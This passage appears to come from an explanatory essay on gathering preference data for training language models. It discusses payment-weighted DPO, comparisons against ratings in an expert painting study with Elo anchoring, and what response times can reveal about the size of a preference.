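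The payments were also hypothetical. The annotators earned about $15 an hour and never had to spend anything on an answer. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier economics research as evidence that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. If people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, the ratios between the amounts don't change, but exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others would distort them. For example, an annotator might name a large sum for a safety correction because it seems responsible, but give an honest amount for better style. Some annotators instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement worth 1. This avoids money, but the multiples depend on how much each person values the reference. The dataset mixes amounts of money and multiples.

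### Training on the amounts

To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO so that it fits the size of each improvement instead of only its direction. The training minimises

*(gap implied by the model − amount)²*

They compared this with ordinary DPO in several tests on people's judgments:

| Test | Winners only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the model a person preferred, 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
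| Ranked new pairs as people did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the published percentages imply that the person was indifferent in 12 of them. In the other 36, the method that used amounts was right 32 times and the one that used only winners was right 4 times. The hypothetical amounts therefore predicted the overall preferences that people gave separately. But the models differed on only three instructions, and each person gave both the amounts and the overall preference, so people may have remembered which improvement they had valued most. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment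 and expanded one that looked promising, which may have made the result look better than it would in a fresh test.

The remaining rows, which come from training an actual language model, are less convincing. Both methods ranked new pairs correctly only slightly more often than chance. Using amounts helped with the pairs that people valued most and hurt on style, which fits the purpose of the method, but the results changed a lot with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the method that used amounts got 65% of new pairs right and ordinary DPO got 50%. With a stronger penalty, both got 34%, which is worse than guessing. The difference on Arena-Hard is about 55% more wins, but from a very low level. On a test of 500 questions, it would mean about 30 wins instead of 19, which is roughly one and a half standard errors.

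In another experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences instead of people. Training on the exact gaps between its scores raised the average reward 50% more than training only on which answer won. This shows how useful the sizes of the gaps could be without noise, but the same reward model also judged the results.

The 56% lower squared error of the model trained on amounts, compared with the one trained on winners, may come partly from the scale of the predictions. Suppose the amounts have a standard deviation of 1, and both models' predictions correlate 0.2 with them, so that neither is better at telling large gaps from small ones. With averages of zero, the squared error is

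*1 + k² − 2 × 0.2 × k*

where *k* is the standard deviation of the predictions. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to make cautious predictions, with *k* = 0.2 and an error of 0.96. A model trained on winners has no reason to do this. If its *k* is 1, its error is 1.60, and the first model's error is 40% lower. If its *k* is 1.3, its error is 2.17, and the first model's is 56% lower.

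Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to match the spread of gaps from Bradley–Terry models, which rules out a crude mismatch between dollars and log-odds, but the example shows that matching the spread isn't enough. A correlation would be a fairer measure, because multiplying all the predictions by a constant doesn't change it. For this purpose, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of gaps, ignoring which answer is ahead. The 56% figure may still reflect real information in the amounts, but it can't show how much.

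### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Ratings can also provide a unit for comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tested this with 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Fifteen experts took part, five for each kind of painting. Each expert first rated all 50 paintings of one kind from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same five criteria, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 choices.

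| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the five experts' rankings (Kendall's *W*) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings by two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Agreement on single pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total working time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

For the third row, the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Comparisons still did better, so their advantage doesn't come only from combining many choices into one ranking. It may come partly from the order of the tasks, since the experts already knew the paintings when they began comparing them.

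The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and they also differed widely in how often they used the extremes. Before rating, they had looked at reference paintings for the different scores, and they could look at them again at any time. Examples alone evidently didn't give the experts a common offset or stretch.

The better rankings also took longer to produce. An expert spent an average of about 28 minutes on ratings and more than 7 hours on comparisons. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons, while a ranking from three experts' ratings correlated 0.910 with the ranking from the whole panel's ratings. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two panel rankings differ, but a developer with a fixed budget might do better by hiring more people to rate than by paying a few to compare half of all pairs.

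### Anchoring comparisons with agreed ratings

The comparisons put the paintings in order, but they don't show whether a painting deserves a 3 or a 4. To find out, the researchers used as anchors a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They calculated a quality score for every painting with the Elo system, which was invented for ranking chess players.

1. For each kind of painting and each criterion, they chose up to two anchors at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, taking the paintings on which the experts' ratings varied least.
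2. They gave every painting a starting quality of 1500 and every anchor a target, with 400 points between neighbouring levels. The targets could be 1100, 1500 and 1900, for instance.
3. They went through the comparisons one by one. After each, the winner gained points and the loser lost points, and an unexpected result moved them further. With the usual chess settings, a painting at 1600 has a 36% chance of beating one at 1700. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points.
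4. After going through all the comparisons, they moved each anchor 15% of the way back to its target. An anchor that had drifted from 1900 to 1960 would return to 1951. They repeated the third and fourth steps 150 times.
5. They converted each quality *q* into a score from 1 to 5 with the formula *1 + 4σ(aq + b)*, choosing *a* and *b* so that the anchors' scores came as close as possible to their average ratings.

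With anchors at exactly 1100, 1500 and 1900, a painting at 1620 would score 3.3. Comparisons determine where the painting falls between the anchors, and ratings determine the anchors' scores.

Replacing the Elo system with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties changed the scores by an average of only 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them. The scores therefore depend little on the method of calculation when anchors are used. But both methods used the same comparisons and anchors, so any error in that data would affect both.

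Using the anchors to set the unit requires assuming that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4. Even perfect agreement among experts that one painting deserves a 3 and another a 4 doesn't show that these steps are equal. The conversion formula also changes the size of the gaps. In the example, the first 400 points above the middle raise a score from 3 to 4, but the next 400 raise it only to 4.6. The researchers chose the spacing of 400 points because it made the two calculations agree best, but that agreement doesn't show that the spacing is right.

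Anchoring could help with the problem of different instructions. Experts never compared a landscape with a flower painting, but the ratings still put both on one scale. A developer could similarly compare poems only with poems and medical answers only with medical answers, and use a few carefully rated answers of each kind as anchors. This would take much less work than rating every answer carefully. It would work only if a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much for a poem as for medical advice, which annotators would have to judge explicitly.

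### Fast choices and slow ones

People often choose faster when one option is clearly better. A developer could record this at no extra cost, because annotation software can store the time of each click. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap. The person chooses the first option when the total reaches *a* and the second when it reaches −*a*. The chance of choosing the first option and the average time are then

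*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a × gap))*

*T = a × tanh(a × gap) / gap*

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When the gap is 0, the average time is *a²*. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) likewise notes that the drift-diffusion model reduces to the standard model of choice in economics if one ignores the times. In the next table, *a* is 1 and the unit of time is four seconds.

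| Gap | Better answer wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |
| 2 | 98% | 1.9 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.0 seconds |

Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 barely changes the win rate but nearly halves the time. Response times are therefore most informative where choices say least about size. If we record a win for the first option as +1 and a loss as −1, and divide the average result by the average time, we get

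*average result / average time = gap / a*

When the gap is 2 and *a* is 1, the average result is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482 units, and dividing the result by the time gives 2. But a more cautious person waits for more evidence and so has a larger *a*. Someone with an *a* of 2 seems to perceive gaps half as large, as Dan does with his stretch of 0.5. A developer can correct for this only by estimating each annotator's caution.

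Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train reward models on both choices and response times. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while adding response times makes it grow much more slowly. In an experiment with pictures generated from text, their method predicted rewards considerably better than training on choices alone. But they simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiment shows what response times could add if people behaved as the model assumes.

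When Kaufmann and colleagues simulated response times, ranking each annotator's choices by speed matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. With real times from MultiPref, this ranking didn't help, even though they compared times only within the same annotator and accounted for text length. They suspect that MultiPref's extra questions, such as the reasons for each choice, obscured how long people took to decide. Simpler annotation tasks may give better results.

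Reading time is a more basic obstacle. In the drift-diffusion model, the recorded time also includes the time spent taking in the options. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this period as constant for pictures, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. Suppose an annotator reads two 300-word answers at 240 words a minute. Reading takes 150 seconds, while the times in the table for an even pair and a pair with a gap of 4 differ by 3 seconds. Twelve extra words would add as much time as that difference. If reading time also varies by 15 seconds from pair to pair for other reasons, a researcher would have to average about 25 comparisons just to reduce this noise to 3 seconds.

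A method can subtract an estimate of the reading time, and Sawarni and colleagues designed theirs so that small errors in this estimate do little harm. But people may start to decide before they have read everything. An annotator who sees "#NAME?" can choose at once, and the short time correctly suggests a large gap. An annotator who compares two long explanations of a medicine may spend ten minutes checking the doses, find a dangerous error and strongly prefer the other answer. Because that choice took so long, the model would estimate that the two answers were nearly equal.
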